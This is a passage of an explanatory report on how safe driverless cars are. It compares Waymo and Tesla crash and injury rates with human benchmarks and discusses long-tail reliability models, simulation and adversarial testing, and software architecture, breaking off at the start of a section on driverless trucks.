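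Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the San Francisco figure may reflect inconsistent police reporting, and the study's data support this. In the San Francisco area, 53% of police-reported human crashes involved an injury, compared with 29% in Phoenix, so the police around San Francisco probably leave many minor crashes out of their records, which makes the human crash rate look lower than it is. Waymo's injury crash rate in San Francisco was about 76% lower than the human rate. The benchmark also covered Oakland and other surrounding areas, while Waymo drove mainly in the dense city.

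In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 3% higher than the human rate, but that is based on only two crashes in about 555,000 miles. With one fewer crash, it would have been 48% lower than the human rate. Crashes with cyclists were also 19% more frequent per mile than for human drivers, based on three crashes, with a confidence interval from 62% less frequent to almost four times as frequent. Waymo's later and larger record includes nine cyclist injury crashes where human drivers would have had 65, so Waymo's cars are unlikely to crash with cyclists more often than human drivers do.

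These results do not apply to other companies. Cruise's driverless cars had 41 crashes that the researchers considered possibly reportable, but Cruise did not publish enough mileage data for them to calculate a rate. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) quotes the institute's president, David Harkey, who calls Waymo's cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

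### Are the comparisons fair to human drivers?

The average human driver is an easy standard to beat, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Teoh and colleagues write that a crash rate below this average does not by itself make a fleet safe. Waymo replies that the average is the right comparison for measuring how its cars change road safety today, and that nobody knows how many miles sober and attentive people drive. An attentive driver in a good car should expect a benefit of less than 82% from switching to a robotaxi.

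A study of insurance claims over 25 million miles found that Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall, and 90% fewer than people driving recent models with better safety equipment. The 90% figure excludes older cars, but the human drivers still include bad ones. Waymo did the study with the reinsurer Swiss Re, so it is not fully independent.

Robotaxis also have fewer people to hurt in a crash because they often travel empty, an advantage that has little to do with driving skill. In the IIHS study, 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes involved an empty car. Six of those had a known or possible injury, compared with 15 of the 33 crashes with people on board. If the empty cars' crashes had caused injuries as often as the others, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 66% instead of 75%, so most of the benefit would remain. Airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside,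 and Waymo's reduction in crashes that deploy them is as large as its reduction in injury crashes.

Empty driving also matters to David Zipper's objection, quoted in Fortune (2026), that nobody yet knows whether a robotaxi trip is more or less likely to end in a crash than an equivalent trip with a human driver. Crash rates per mile do not directly answer this. If a robotaxi drove one empty mile for each mile with a passenger, each passenger mile would involve two miles of risk, and the 68% reduction would shrink to 36%. The objection was stronger in January 2026, before the IIHS study, but part of it still stands because Waymo's published mileage does not separate empty from occupied driving. Human-driven taxis also travel empty part of the time, so empty miles matter most in a comparison with private cars.

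Extra traffic could also cancel part of the benefit. Waymo argues that overall driving would have to rise by more than 80% before its cars caused a net increase in crashes, and calls such a rise unrealistic. The 80% figure is too low. If its cars have 18% of the human crash rate, they could drive more than five times the miles they replace before crashes increased. But this assumes that the rides replace car journeys. A robotaxi ride that replaces a train journey adds some risk to the road, however well the car drives.

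Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) object that Waymo's cars drive only on mapped urban roads. Matching by place and road type addresses this objection only for the streets where the cars operate. The comparison excludes freeways because Waymo has driven too few miles on them, so it doesn't count the cars' entries into closed freeway lanes. The 82% reduction therefore doesn't show how the cars would perform on freeways or in a snowstorm in Minneapolis.

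### What can be said about deaths?

Waymo does not publish a separate figure for fatal crashes and says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. In the IIHS data, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles. At that rate, they would have been in roughly six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles.

Waymo counts fatal and serious-injury crashes together, and reports only about three in total. So at most about three were fatal, unless Waymo is still missing a police report on a crash. This table shows how likely such a low count would be if Waymo's cars were exactly as dangerous as human drivers.

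| Fatal crashes among the three | Chance of so few at the human rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% |
| 1 | 2% |
| 2 | 6% |
| 3 | 15% |

Waymo could claim a statistically significant reduction with none or one, but not with two or three, even though its rate would still be half the human rate or less. The number may also include crashes that no robotaxi could prevent, such as when a speeding driver hits cars waiting at a red light.

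Indirect evidence also suggests that driverless cars would reduce deaths. On the roads in these comparisons, roughly one in ten human crashes with serious injuries or worse is fatal, so a fleet that avoids 95% of them will probably avoid most deaths too. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But Waymo ran the simulation itself, and it covered only crashes of the kind that people cause. A driverless car could also kill someone in a way that no human driver would, as the Cruise car nearly did when it drove off with a pedestrian underneath.

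The uncertainty should shrink fairly soon, because Waymo's fleet drives 4 million miles a week. Human drivers covering that many miles each week would have a fatal crash about every 11 weeks.

### Zero injuries in Tesla's driverless taxis

In July 2026, Tesla announced that its cars had driven more than 380,000 miles without a human on board to supervise and with no "notable" safety incident, according to Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*. Live in the Future calculated that a human driver would have had about a 35% chance of the same result, so the announcement was almost worthless as evidence of safety.

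Tesla's robotaxi service had reached a total of about 3.11 million miles by 18 October, with 2.12 million in Austin and the rest in Dallas, Houston and three cities in Florida. TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* summarises the company's first safety report on the service, in which Tesla reports no injuries, no deployed airbags and no collisions with pedestrians or cyclists. Tesla estimates that human drivers would have had 9.1 injury crashes, 4.1 crashes with an airbag deployment and slightly more than 0.5 collisions with a pedestrian or cyclist.

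If Tesla's cars were as safe as human drivers, the chance of no injury crashes would be *e*^(−9.1), or about one in 9,000, and the chance of no airbag deployments would be about 1.7%. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the true injury crash rate is 0.96 per million miles, about a third of Tesla's human benchmark. The record does not show that Tesla's cars are safer than Waymo's. At Waymo's rate of 0.67 per million miles, Tesla's cars would be expected to have about two injury crashes over the same distance, with about a 12% chance of having none.

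The same miles are too few to assess the risk of deaths. Human drivers would be in about 0.07 fatal crashes over 3.11 million miles, so they would have none 93% of the time. A fleet ten times as deadly would still have about a 50% chance of no deaths. Data on particular conditions is also limited. Tesla's cars drove 113,000 miles in rain, and its average benchmark implies about a third of an injury crash over that distance, which is too few to settle the argument about cameras in bad weather.

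The figure of 9.1 expected injury crashes depends on Tesla's benchmark of 2.9 per million miles. Waymo's benchmark for Austin is similar, at 3.25. The uncorrected police figure in the IIHS study is only 1.42, which would give 4.4 expected injury crashes. Even then, the chance of having none would be only about 1%. The conclusion holds unless Tesla has overstated the human rate by a factor of about three.

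The zero is disputed. Motorhead counted 24 driverless Tesla crashes in NHTSA's data through September and says one left someone needing hospital treatment. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*, which covers only the Cybercab, reports two injury crashes, both in tests with a driver on board. Perhaps Tesla applied narrower criteria, or Motorhead counted a crash that does not belong in the driverless record. The crash report should settle this. One injury would not change the main result, because at the human rate, which would have produced 9.1, the chance of one or fewer is still only about 0.1%.

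Most of the miles are also very recent. James (2026) reported in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* that the fleet had just passed one million miles on 3 September, so about two-thirds of the total came in the following six and a half weeks. An injury reported weeks after the crash might not yet appear in the figures.

### What do monitored miles and low speeds change?

Tesla leaves out miles with a safety driver or monitor on board, including all its taxi rides in the San Francisco Bay Area. This is the right choice for measuring the software alone, because a monitor can prevent crashes, but it also excludes some crashes that did happen. Bloomberg Government's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026) covers the period from June 2025, when human monitors accompanied most or all of the cars. Motorhead counts 19 crashes with monitors so far, two of which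 caused injuries. Injuries that occur even with a monitor on board are a reason to worry about the same software without one.

The strictest test would add those two injuries and Motorhead's disputed one to the driverless record without adding any of the monitored miles. That gives three injury crashes where human drivers would have had 9.1. If driverless cars crashed at the human rate, the chance of three or fewer would be about 2%. The driverless cars still have an advantage, but it is much less impressive.

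Driverless cars look less safe when minor crashes are counted, but minor crash rates are hard to compare. EVXL's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* (2026) compares the rate for the first 14 crashes with three human benchmarks. Tesla's rate is nine times the rate of police-reported crashes, four times Tesla's own figure for minor collisions and 3.5 times an estimate that includes unreported crashes. The first comparison is the least fair, because a robotaxi company has to report scrapes that most people would never mention to the police.

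Motorhead's 24 driverless crashes happened in nearly 2 million miles. If about 22% of them were serious enough for a person to report, as in the IIHS study, the rate would be roughly 2.6 per million miles, compared with 3.5 for human drivers around Austin. That would be a small advantage at best. The 22% share could be higher for Tesla, because NHTSA stopped requiring reports of many very minor crashes in June 2025.

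The trend is better than Motorhead suggests, because the crash rate per mile fell by more than half even though the monthly number of crashes rose. Nine of the 24 crashes happened by the end of July, when the fleet had driven little more than 380,000 miles. The other 15 happened in August and September, over about 1.6 million miles.

According to Webtekno, the median speed of the cars in Tesla's 43 robotaxi crash reports was about 1.6 km/h, and the service does not use motorways. Waymo's cars were also stopped or moving at no more than 5 mph in 34 of the 64 crashes in the IIHS study, because in many robotaxi crashes someone else runs into a stationary car. The low median therefore does not show that Tesla's taxis usually drive slowly.

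The choice of roads matters more, because injuries become more likely as speed rises. A fleet that keeps to slower streets will injure fewer people even if its software drives no better than a human. If Tesla compared its taxis with human driving that included faster roads, its estimate of 9.1 injury crashes is too high. Its clean record would be good evidence of safety on slower streets, but not on motorways.

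### Why can't supervised miles answer the question?

Tesla has far more data on Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which owners used for nearly 2 billion miles in 2025. In its evidence for European regulators, Tesla reports that cars using the system had fewer major collisions than Teslas driven manually with active safety features on. The reported reduction was 69% on arterial roads, 50% on smaller urban through roads and 40% on local streets.

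These rates measure the software and its driver together. If the software makes a dangerous error every 50,000 miles and the driver corrects 99% of them, the car crashes once every 5 million miles. Without a driver, it would crash every 50,000 miles, far more often than a human driver does. The crash rate would be the same if the software made ten times as many errors and the driver caught 99.9% of them. Crash data alone can't distinguish these cases, even if Tesla collects billions more miles.

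A person supervising self-driving software may well be safer than a person driving alone, because software and people tend to make different mistakes. That is the relevant comparison for an owner deciding whether to switch the system on, but it is skewed if drivers use the software mainly on easier miles.

Tesla counts crashes that happen shortly after the system switches off, as aggregoctt's *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data* explains, so a last-second handover does not remove a crash from the figures. Tesla publishes no injury rates for supervised driving because it collects the data automatically from the cars. It uses airbag deployments as a substitute, but hitting a pedestrian may not set off the airbags, so this measure can miss serious harm to people outside the car.

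The company also reports that engineers in Europe drove 793,000 supervised miles without a collision "due to" the system's performance. The rule of three gives an upper limit of about 3.8 such collisions per million miles, so the result would be weak evidence even without a trained driver at the wheel. The count also leaves out collisions that others caused, which human benchmarks normally include, so zero is easier to reach.

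### How can a safer fleet fail where people would not?

Waymo's low crash rate is compatible with its cars' trouble with school buses, floodwater and closed lanes, because an average depends mostly on common situations. Suppose that 99.9% of a fleet's miles are ordinary, and that its cars have one crash per million of those miles where human drivers have four. Suppose also that in the other 0.1%, its cars have 200 crashes per million miles and human drivers have ten. The fleet's overall rate is then 1.2 crashes per million miles, which is 70% lower than the human rate of 4.0, even though its cars crash 20 times as often as human drivers in unusual situations.

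People cause many crashes by speeding, drinking or looking away. A robotaxi does none of these things, which prevents far more crashes than its misunderstandings cause. But odd situations account for a larger share of the crashes that remain. In the example, they account for one in six of the fleet's crashes and only one in 400 of the human drivers'. Road workers and children getting off a school bus could face a higher risk from such a fleet while most other people face a lower one.

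Crash records also leave out dangerous behaviour that hurts nobody. Waymo's illegal school-bus passings led to citations and a recall, but no known collision, so they do not lower its 82% figure. A robotaxi that blocks a fire engine does not lower it either. TecnoAndroid reports that NHTSA is looking into claims that Tesla's robotaxis exceeded speed limits near schools, again without a collision. If a car hits a child only once in 1,000 times that it passes a stopped school bus, its crash record will not show the danger for a long time.

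Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state highway-safety officials, told Smart Cities Dive that self-driving technologies should be judged by data over millions of miles and not by "a single viral video". He is right about the average crash rate, but a video can still be valuable evidence of a defect, because thousands of cars run the same software.

This shared software also weakens the statistics, because the rule of three and the usual confidence intervals assume that crashes happen independently. That assumption is a good approximation when other drivers run into robotaxis one at a time, as in most of Waymo's crashes so far. It would fail if a single fault caused crashes across a whole fleet on the same day, and 271 million miles without such a day do not show how likely one is.

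## Why does each further gain in reliability take longer?

Engineers improve self-driving software largely by finding and correcting its mistakes. The most common mistakes turn up first, so the rest are rarer, and a fleet has to drive further to find each one. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's AI work until 2022, calls this a "march of nines". Elon Musk used the same phrase in July 2026 to explain why Tesla's robotaxi fleet was still so small.

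### The march of nines

A system that works 90% of the time has one nine of reliability, one that works 99% of the time has two, and one that works 99.9% of the time has three. In an October 2025 interview, quoted in the essay *Self-driving cars aren’t nearly a solved problem*, Karpathy said that "every single nine is the same amount of work". After a faultless ride around Palo Alto in an early Waymo car in about 2014, he thought the technology was very close. He now regards a good demonstration as evidence of only the first nine. By his rough estimate, Tesla gained two or three nines during his five years there.

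If each added nine of reliability takes the same work, that work prevents fewer failures each time. Going from 90% to 99% prevents 90 failures in every 1,000 attempts, but going from 99% to 99.9% prevents only 9. The early nines also have little commercial value. *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, an essay on an online forum, gives the example of a car that needs a human to prevent an accident on one trip in a hundred. Since nobody knows which trip it will be, the car needs a human on every trip.

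In July 2025, Musk expected Tesla's robotaxis to serve about half the US population by the end of that year. He later promised at least 500 vehicles in the Austin area alone. In June 2026, the entire fleet had 59 vehicles in three Texas cities, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla robotaxis stall as Musk’s self-driving hype hits real-world traffic* (2026). On an earnings call the next month, Musk said Tesla would ideally want to be 99.999999% reliable, or eight nines. He called the march of nines "the only thing really constraining our growth in Robotaxi", according to a forum post titled *The long road to autonomous vehicle safety*.

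That target is hard to interpret because Musk did not say what the percentage counts. If it counts miles without a failure, eight nines means one failure in 100 million miles. American roads have a police-reported crash about every 530,000 miles, which is between five and six nines, and a death about every 79 million miles, which is nearly eight. A car with eight nines would be slightly safer than average if a failure means a death, but almost 190 times as safe if it means a crash of any kind. Version 14 of Full Self-Driving averaged 1,950 miles per critical intervention in June 2026, which is a little over three nines, though many of those interventions probably did not prevent a crash.

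Tesla also faced constraints other than reliability. On the same call, its head of vehicle engineering cited regulations that differ from city to city, and its finance chief mentioned operational as well as software problems, according to The Standard's *Tesla's once-bullish tone on robotaxis shifts* (2026). Still, Musk may have named the main constraint when he said that regulators would "immediately clamp down" if Tesla injured even one person, as quoted in Teslarati's *Tesla Robotaxi's slow rollout gets explanation from Elon Musk* (2026).

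### How slowly does a long tail shrink?

A simple model suggests that the later nines could take much more driving than the early ones. Suppose that a car meets situation *i* with probability *p*ᵢ in any given mile and mishandles it every time, until engineers fix the fault. They do this perfectly after the first encounter. The chance that the fleet has not met the situation after *m* miles is about *e*^(−*p*ᵢ*m*). Adding up all the situations gives the expected number of failures per mile that remain:

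*R*(*m*) = Σ *p*ᵢ*e*^(−*p*ᵢ*m*)

With only one common fault, *R* falls exponentially. If the fault occurs once every 1,000 miles, the chance that the fleet has not encountered it after 10,000 miles is about one in 22,000.

A long tail shrinks much more slowly. Suppose that the most common situation arises once in 1,000 miles, the second a quarter as often, the third a ninth as often and so on, so that *p*ᵢ = *c*/*i*², where *c* is 1/1,000. After the first few thousand miles, the sum is close to

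*R*(*m*) ≈ ½√(*πc*/*m*)

| Miles driven | Situations met and fixed | Miles between remaining failures |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5 | 3,600 |
| 1 million | 56 | 36,000 |
| 100 million | 560 | 360,000 |
| 10 billion | 5,600 | 3.6 million |

To gain one more nine of reliability, the fleet has to drive 100 times as far, and its engineers have to fix ten times as many situations. After a million miles, the fleet has met nearly every situation that arises once every 100,000 miles, but very few of those that arise once every 100 million. Most of the remaining risk comes from a great many situations that each arise less than once in a million miles and add very little risk on their own.

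This model's numbers are illustrative and do not describe any real fleet. It assumes situations are separate, equally serious and unchanging, that engineers notice every failure, and that each fix works without side effects. Some of these assumptions are too optimistic, but the model is too pessimistic in other ways, because one fix may also cover similar situations the fleet has not met, and engineers can find some faults without driving.

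The result also depends on how quickly the frequencies fall. A tenfold gain takes about 32 times the miles if *p*ᵢ is proportional to 1/*i*³, but 1,000 times if it is proportional to 1/*i*^1.5. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of this exponent for real driving.

The model seems more pessimistic than Karpathy's rule, but both can hold if the fleet keeps growing. Waymo drove more than half of its 271 million driverless miles after September 2025, so its total doubled in about nine months. If the total kept doubling at that pace, it would grow a hundredfold in about five years, compared with about 130 years at a constant 4 million miles a week.

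### Koopman's heavy tail ceiling

Two cars can have the same failure rate today but improve by very different amounts with the same testing. In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a talk at a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) imagined two cars that each meet an unsafe surprise once every million miles. The first car's failures come from 100 kinds of surprise, each arising once every 100 million miles. In a billion miles of testing, its engineers see each kind about ten times and, with luck, fix them all. The second car's failures come from 100,000 kinds, each arising once every 100 billion miles. A billion test miles reveal only about 1% of them. After the engineers fix those, the car still goes only 1.01 million miles between surprises.

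Although the two cars fail at the same rate, their engineers could tell them apart, because the first car keeps repeating the same failures while almost every failure in the second is new. How often a company's incidents repeat is therefore useful evidence of how much it can still improve reliability by fixing failures. Waymo's cars have repeatedly passed school buses and entered closed lanes. That is bad for safety, but it means that some of the remaining risk comes from situations common enough to work on.

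Koopman calls the limit on this method a "heavy tail ceiling". In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), he wrote that a heavy tail of surprises could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety by driving, failing and fixing alone. A car would also have to cope with novelty and detect when something has surprised it. He presented the heavy tail as a possibility. *What's Hard About Long Tails?* concludes that long tails "cannot be handled by iterative improvement". The failure rate in the model keeps falling as the fleet drives, so that conclusion is too strong, though the rate may fall too slowly to be of practical use.

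### The curse of rarity

Even when a rare event is in the training data, a neural network may learn very little from it. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, attribute this to how networks are trained. The software estimates how a small change in each parameter would affect the network's performance, averages the estimates over many examples and adjusts the parameters. Most driving examples contain almost no information about avoiding a crash, but they still add random variation to the average.

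Suppose one example in a million contains a useful signal of size 1, and every example adds noise of size 1. The average signal is then a millionth, while the noise in an average over *n* examples is 1/√*n*, so the two are equal only when *n* reaches a trillion. If engineers could pick out the useful examples beforehand, a single one would give them the same signal-to-noise ratio, and they could expect to find one by searching about a million examples.

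Liu and Feng prove more generally that keeping only the useful examples leaves the expected result unchanged and, if one example in a million is useful, reduces the variance at least a millionfold. The variance reduction assumes that ordinary examples are as noisy as useful ones, which they consider realistic early in training, when the network's parameters are still close to random. This assumption is presumably less realistic later, so the trillion examples are closer to a worst case than a forecast.

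Picking out the useful examples is hard. The network has to learn from near misses in which the car did the right thing, as well as from crashes. Much of the recording before a crash may be uninformative, up to the moment another driver does something dangerous. Research on unbalanced data usually deals with categories that differ in frequency by a factor of about 100, according to Liu and Feng, while in driving the factor can be a million.

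The two researchers also wrote in 2022 that self-driving cars were significantly less safe than human drivers. That is no longer true of Waymo on city streets, but their argument about training does not depend on that claim.

### Failed fixes, new cities and larger fleets

The model assumes that every fix works, but real fixes can fail, as Waymo found when it trained its cars with the Austin school district's buses. A failed fix does limited damage if engineers notice and try again. If each attempt had an even chance of success, the fleet in the model would need twice as many miles to reach the same reliability. A fix that only seems to have worked is more dangerous. In a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week, a situation that arises once in 100 million miles comes up about every 25 weeks, so months can pass before the cars get a chance to fail again.

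Fixes can also be too narrow. Koopman showed examples in which software failed to detect a person because the person was next to a light pole. Training the software on more pictures of people next to light poles might correct this without helping it detect someone next to a tree.

Changing one behaviour can also disturb another, as Waymo's August 2025 release did around school buses. So engineers have to test each release on the situations they have already fixed as well as on the new ones. In the model, the number of situations already fixed grows tenfold with each added nine of reliability.

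Expanding into new cities adds situations that the cars must handle. Koopman's examples of local habits include chairs that residents put out to reserve parking spaces, and the "Pittsburgh left", in which a driver turns left in front of oncoming traffic just as the light turns green. Suppose a fleet goes 360,000 miles between failures in its old cities but only 36,000 in a new one. If a tenth of its miles are in the new city, its average drops to about 190,000 miles, even though the cars drive no worse than before in the old cities.

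Higher speeds also make familiar situations harder to handle. A car at 65 mph needs nearly seven times the braking distance of a car at 25 mph, so it has to recognise a row of cones from much further away. Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes even after years of experience on city streets.

A larger fleet encounters every kind of event more often. Vincent Vanhoucke, an engineer at Waymo, said in an interview quoted in *Self-driving cars aren't nearly a solved problem* that its cars encounter things a driver might experience once in a lifetime "pretty much every week, or maybe every month". The fleet has since grown and now drives 4 million miles a week, so an event that occurs once in a million miles happens about four times a week.

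A larger fleet gives engineers more failures to learn from, but it also raises the standard they have to meet. Waymo plans to expand its fleet fivefold by the end of 2027. If each car drives as much as before, the failure rate per mile must fall by four-fifths to keep the weekly number of failures constant. In the model, a reduction that large takes 25 times the total miles, or nearly 7 billion for Waymo. The public may therefore hear about more failures even if Waymo's cars become more reliable.

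### Can simulation find the cases first?

Finding rare failures in simulation would spare a company from waiting for them on the road. The simplest method is to replay a recorded drive with new software in control. Waymo considers this insufficient because the recorded traffic does not respond to the car. For example, if the new software brakes earlier than the old software, the recorded car behind may drive through the simulated car. In closed-loop simulation, the other vehicles react to the car.

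Waymo reports driving tens of billions of miles in simulation, and it uses an automated "Critic" to look for bad driving in both simulated and real trips. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes how, after the Critic flags an incident, the company generates better responses to it, trains the software on them and tests the result in simulation. This automates much of the driving, failing and fixing that Koopman doubts will be enough. It could keep the work per nine roughly constant while the number of fixes grows tenfold. But Waymo does not say how many road failures it found in simulation first, and its simulations evidently did not reveal what the August 2025 release would do around school buses.

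Koopman objected in 2018 that simulation, like a test track, "only tests things you have thought of". Simulators can now generate traffic, so engineers no longer have to script every scene. This weakens his objection, but a simulator must still include the elements that make up an edge case. Waymo writes that no amount of simulation can replicate the range of situations its cars meet when they drive without a human driver.

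Simulating ordinary traffic would also be an inefficient way to find rare events. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018), O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues used importance sampling, which makes dangerous behaviour artificially common and corrects for this afterwards. Suppose a certain crash occurs in one simulated drive in a million. If engineers change the traffic so that it occurs in one drive in 100, then 10,000 drives produce about 100 crashes to study. The engineers count each as a ten-thousandth of a crash when they calculate the real rate. Liu and Feng point out that the method's errors can grow exponentially with the number of variables, so most such tests cover short scenes with few vehicles.

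Dangerous scenes are also useless for testing if real traffic would never produce them. Earlier programs for generating crash scenes often made another vehicle accelerate into the test car without trying to brake. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used reconstructions of real crashes to guide the simulated drivers, who notice a danger and react, though sometimes too late. The method generated more than 4,000 crashes and near misses from 1,000 recorded city scenes of 20 seconds each. Its mix of crash types was closer to that of real crashes than the mixes from two competing methods. Five planning programs also differed more in the generated scenes than in ordinary driving.

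This is a better test of collision avoidance, but it imitates human drivers' crashes. It will include many speeding drivers and sudden lane changes, but few cases like a robotaxi following a row of cones into a closed lane, because people rarely make that mistake.

Another approach trains the car against an opponent. In *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026), a second program controls other traffic and looks for movements that the car handles badly. It chooses each movement *Y* with a probability proportional to

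*P*(*Y*)*e*^(−*J*(*Y*)/*τ*)

Here *P*(*Y*) is how likely the movement is in normal traffic, *J*(*Y*) is the car's score when it happens, and *τ* sets how strongly the opponent favors difficult cases. Suppose another driver stays in lane 99% of the time, which gives the car a score of 10, and cuts in 1% of the time, which gives it a score of 0. With *τ* set to 2, the opponent chooses the cut-in about 60% of the time. Including *P*(*Y*) makes the opponent less likely to choose attacks that would never happen on a real road.

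The opponent keeps learning as the car improves, because a fixed set of hard cases soon becomes easy and the car's remaining weaknesses lie in rarer situations. The researchers report that this training improved how cars handled dangerous situations they had not met in training. Those tests took place in simulation, and the opponent can only move other traffic, so it would not reveal that a car drives into floodwater or misunderstands a police officer.

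### Will language models or larger models shorten the tail?

A model trained on text and pictures from the internet may contain information about situations that no fleet has recorded. Waymo's software includes a vision-language model, which uses this kind of general knowledge to interpret camera images. Waymo gives the example of a vehicle burning beside a clear lane, where the model can signal that the car should take another route or turn around. Waymo says such models are too slow and too poor at judging space to control a car, so a faster system does the immediate driving.

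In published tests, this approach still falls far short of the reliability a driverless car needs. *Cognitive Dual-Process Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that processes simple scenes quickly and reasons step by step about difficult ones. It chose the correct general action, such as a lane change, in 80.14% of 574 test scenes. It reduced the average delay by 17.39% compared with reasoning about every scene. It did worse in extra tests with poor visibility and in tests that required reasoning about traffic signs.

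An accuracy of 80% is less than one nine, although wrong answers in such a test are often harmless and the planner used a fairly small model. A more basic difficulty with the design is that a small network has to identify which scenes need careful reasoning. If that network classifies an odd scene as routine, the planner takes the fast path and doesn't use the language model's knowledge.

Larger models and more data should also help. Waymo says that its move to fewer, larger models lets it benefit from the scaling laws behind recent progress in language models. A scaling law usually has the form

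error ∝ *N*^(−*α*)

where *N* is the amount of data or computing power and *α* is a measured exponent. To reduce the error tenfold, a company must increase *N* by a factor of 10^(1/*α*). If *α* is ½, it needs a hundredfold increase, exactly as in the long-tail model, and if *α* is ¼ it needs a ten-thousandfold increase. A scaling law therefore makes progress more predictable without necessarily making it cheap. Waymo's article gives no exponent. A law measured on average driving error could also say little about rare failures, which hardly affect the average.

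Waymo also uses its largest models to train smaller ones that can run in the car. Training can then use far more computing power than a vehicle could carry, and the company says the smaller models improve more as a result. This is plausible, since the method is common elsewhere in AI, but the article gives no measurements to support it.

### One network or a separate checker?

Companies disagree about which kind of software will learn to handle the long tail of rare situations fastest. Tesla, Britain's Wayve and Canada's Waabi are developing end-to-end systems, which they say are capable of humanlike reasoning, according to Axios. Waymo has also tried end-to-end software, but Srikanth Thirumalai, its head of onboard software, says such systems on their own did not meet the company's safety standard at the scale it operates.

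The systems are more alike than this suggests. Waymo trains its main model as a whole, so a bad driving decision can lead to corrections all the way back to perception. But Waymo also has the model explicitly list objects, lanes and other features. A separate program in the car then checks each proposed path and is supposed to block any that would exceed a physical limit, break a traffic law or risk a collision.

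Koopman described this arrangement in 2018 as a "doer" and a "checker". The doer can be complicated and unreliable because the checker is fully responsible for safety. The checker has to be simple enough for engineers to verify by conventional methods. In one example from his talk, safety software enforced the speed limit of an 8.5-tonne vehicle. Waymo describes its checker as AI-based, with techniques from reinforcement learning and generative AI, so engineers can't verify it by those methods.

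A speed limit is also easy to check because the vehicle can measure its own speed, but the software has to interpret the scene to check that a lane is open. Suppose the doer proposes a dangerous path once in 10,000 miles and the checker misses one in 1,000 of these. If their mistakes are unrelated, a dangerous path gets through once in 10 million miles. But if a tenth of the dangerous paths come from a perception error that affects both, one gets through about every 100,000 miles. The Waymo cars that drove into closed freeway lanes in the autumn of 2026 presumably had this checker on board, and it did not stop them.

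The best argument for end-to-end learning is that it may reduce the number of situations engineers have to deal with separately. A hand-written rule about cones helps only with cones, while a network that has learned how people drive around obstacles might also handle barrels and fallen branches. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, told investors that Tesla had spread its small fleet over several cities to prove that its software works "without too much effort per city", as quoted by Teslarati. Karpathy also thinks Tesla's strategy is the more scalable one, though he helped create it.

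In Teslarati's *Tesla flexes incredible Robotaxi metric that skeptics will hate* (2026), Elluswamy calls the first 380,000 driverless miles a "huge validation" of Tesla's approach, but so short a record proved very little. According to The Standard, the service areas in Houston, Miami, Tampa and Orlando were also limited to outlying or quieter districts, so they were not a hard test of whether the software works anywhere. The longer record to October is good evidence that an end-to-end system can drive alone within those limits, but it is too short to show much about situations that arise once in 10 million miles.

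Waymo has far more driverless miles, but its argument against end-to-end systems relies on internal tests that it has not published. The stronger argument for Waymo's design is that engineers can trace faults in it more easily. Koopman thinks end-to-end learning produces sophisticated behaviour with less initial engineering, but that unwanted behaviour can then take a lot of work to remove. If he is right, end-to-end systems would need less work for early gains in reliability and more for later ones. Nobody has published a comparison of how long each kind of company takes to fix a fault, so this remains a reasonable guess.

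### Is progress speeding up?

Driverless services are growing much faster than they did a few years ago. Waymo had about 600 vehicles in 2020 and 2,000 in August 2025, according to *Self-driving cars aren't nearly a solved problem*. It reached about 4,000 only 14 months later. The insurers' study of its crashes, which used data up to the end of 2024, covered its driverless cars in four urban areas, and the company now operates in 15 American cities. It provides more than 500,000 rides a week, according to *Tesla*, an article in the Austrian magazine trend.

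Tesla's growth has been more sudden. In July 2026, when the company had a few dozen robotaxis, Elluswamy said that the number of robotaxi miles was "literally exponential" but still at an early stage. Tesla's driverless total then grew from 380,000 miles to 3.1 million in under three months, doubling about once a month. That pace can't last long, but he was right that the small fleet in July was a poor guide to how much it would drive by autumn.

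These figures measure deployment, which can grow for reasons other than better software. Companies have raised more money, obtained permits and bought more vehicles, and they can launch in a new city by starting with its easiest streets. Tesla may also have become willing to accept more risk. A better sign of progress would be if companies began driverless rides sooner after arriving in a new city, with operating limits as wide as in their older cities. Neither company has published consistent data on how long this takes.

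Some evidence about the software itself also points to faster progress. In the volunteers' records of Full Self-Driving, the distance between critical interventions roughly tripled in the three years to mid-2025, then grew about fivefold in the next year. Changes in who was driving, and where, could explain part of the jump. But even a threefold gain would mean that Tesla achieved in one year what had previously taken it three. At 1,950 miles between critical interventions, one volunteer can still meet several serious faults in a year, so engineers have plenty of common failures to fix. The model predicts fast progress at that stage, so these gains don't show that the later nines will come as quickly.

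## What remains before driverless trucks run at scale?

Long-distance freight looks easier for driverless software than city taxi rides. A truck can spend most of its trip on a freeway, with no junctions and hardly any pedestrians, and then drive the same road back. But a loaded American truck can weigh 80,000 pounds (36 tonnes), about 18 times as much as a large car, and it needs far more room to stop. By late 2026 Aurora was hauling freight across the southern United States with nobody driving, but it had at most a few dozen trucks doing this and wants 30,000 by 2030.

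### How far ahead must a truck detect danger?

A vehicle that travels at speed *v*, starts braking after a delay *t* and then slows at a rate *a* needs a distance of

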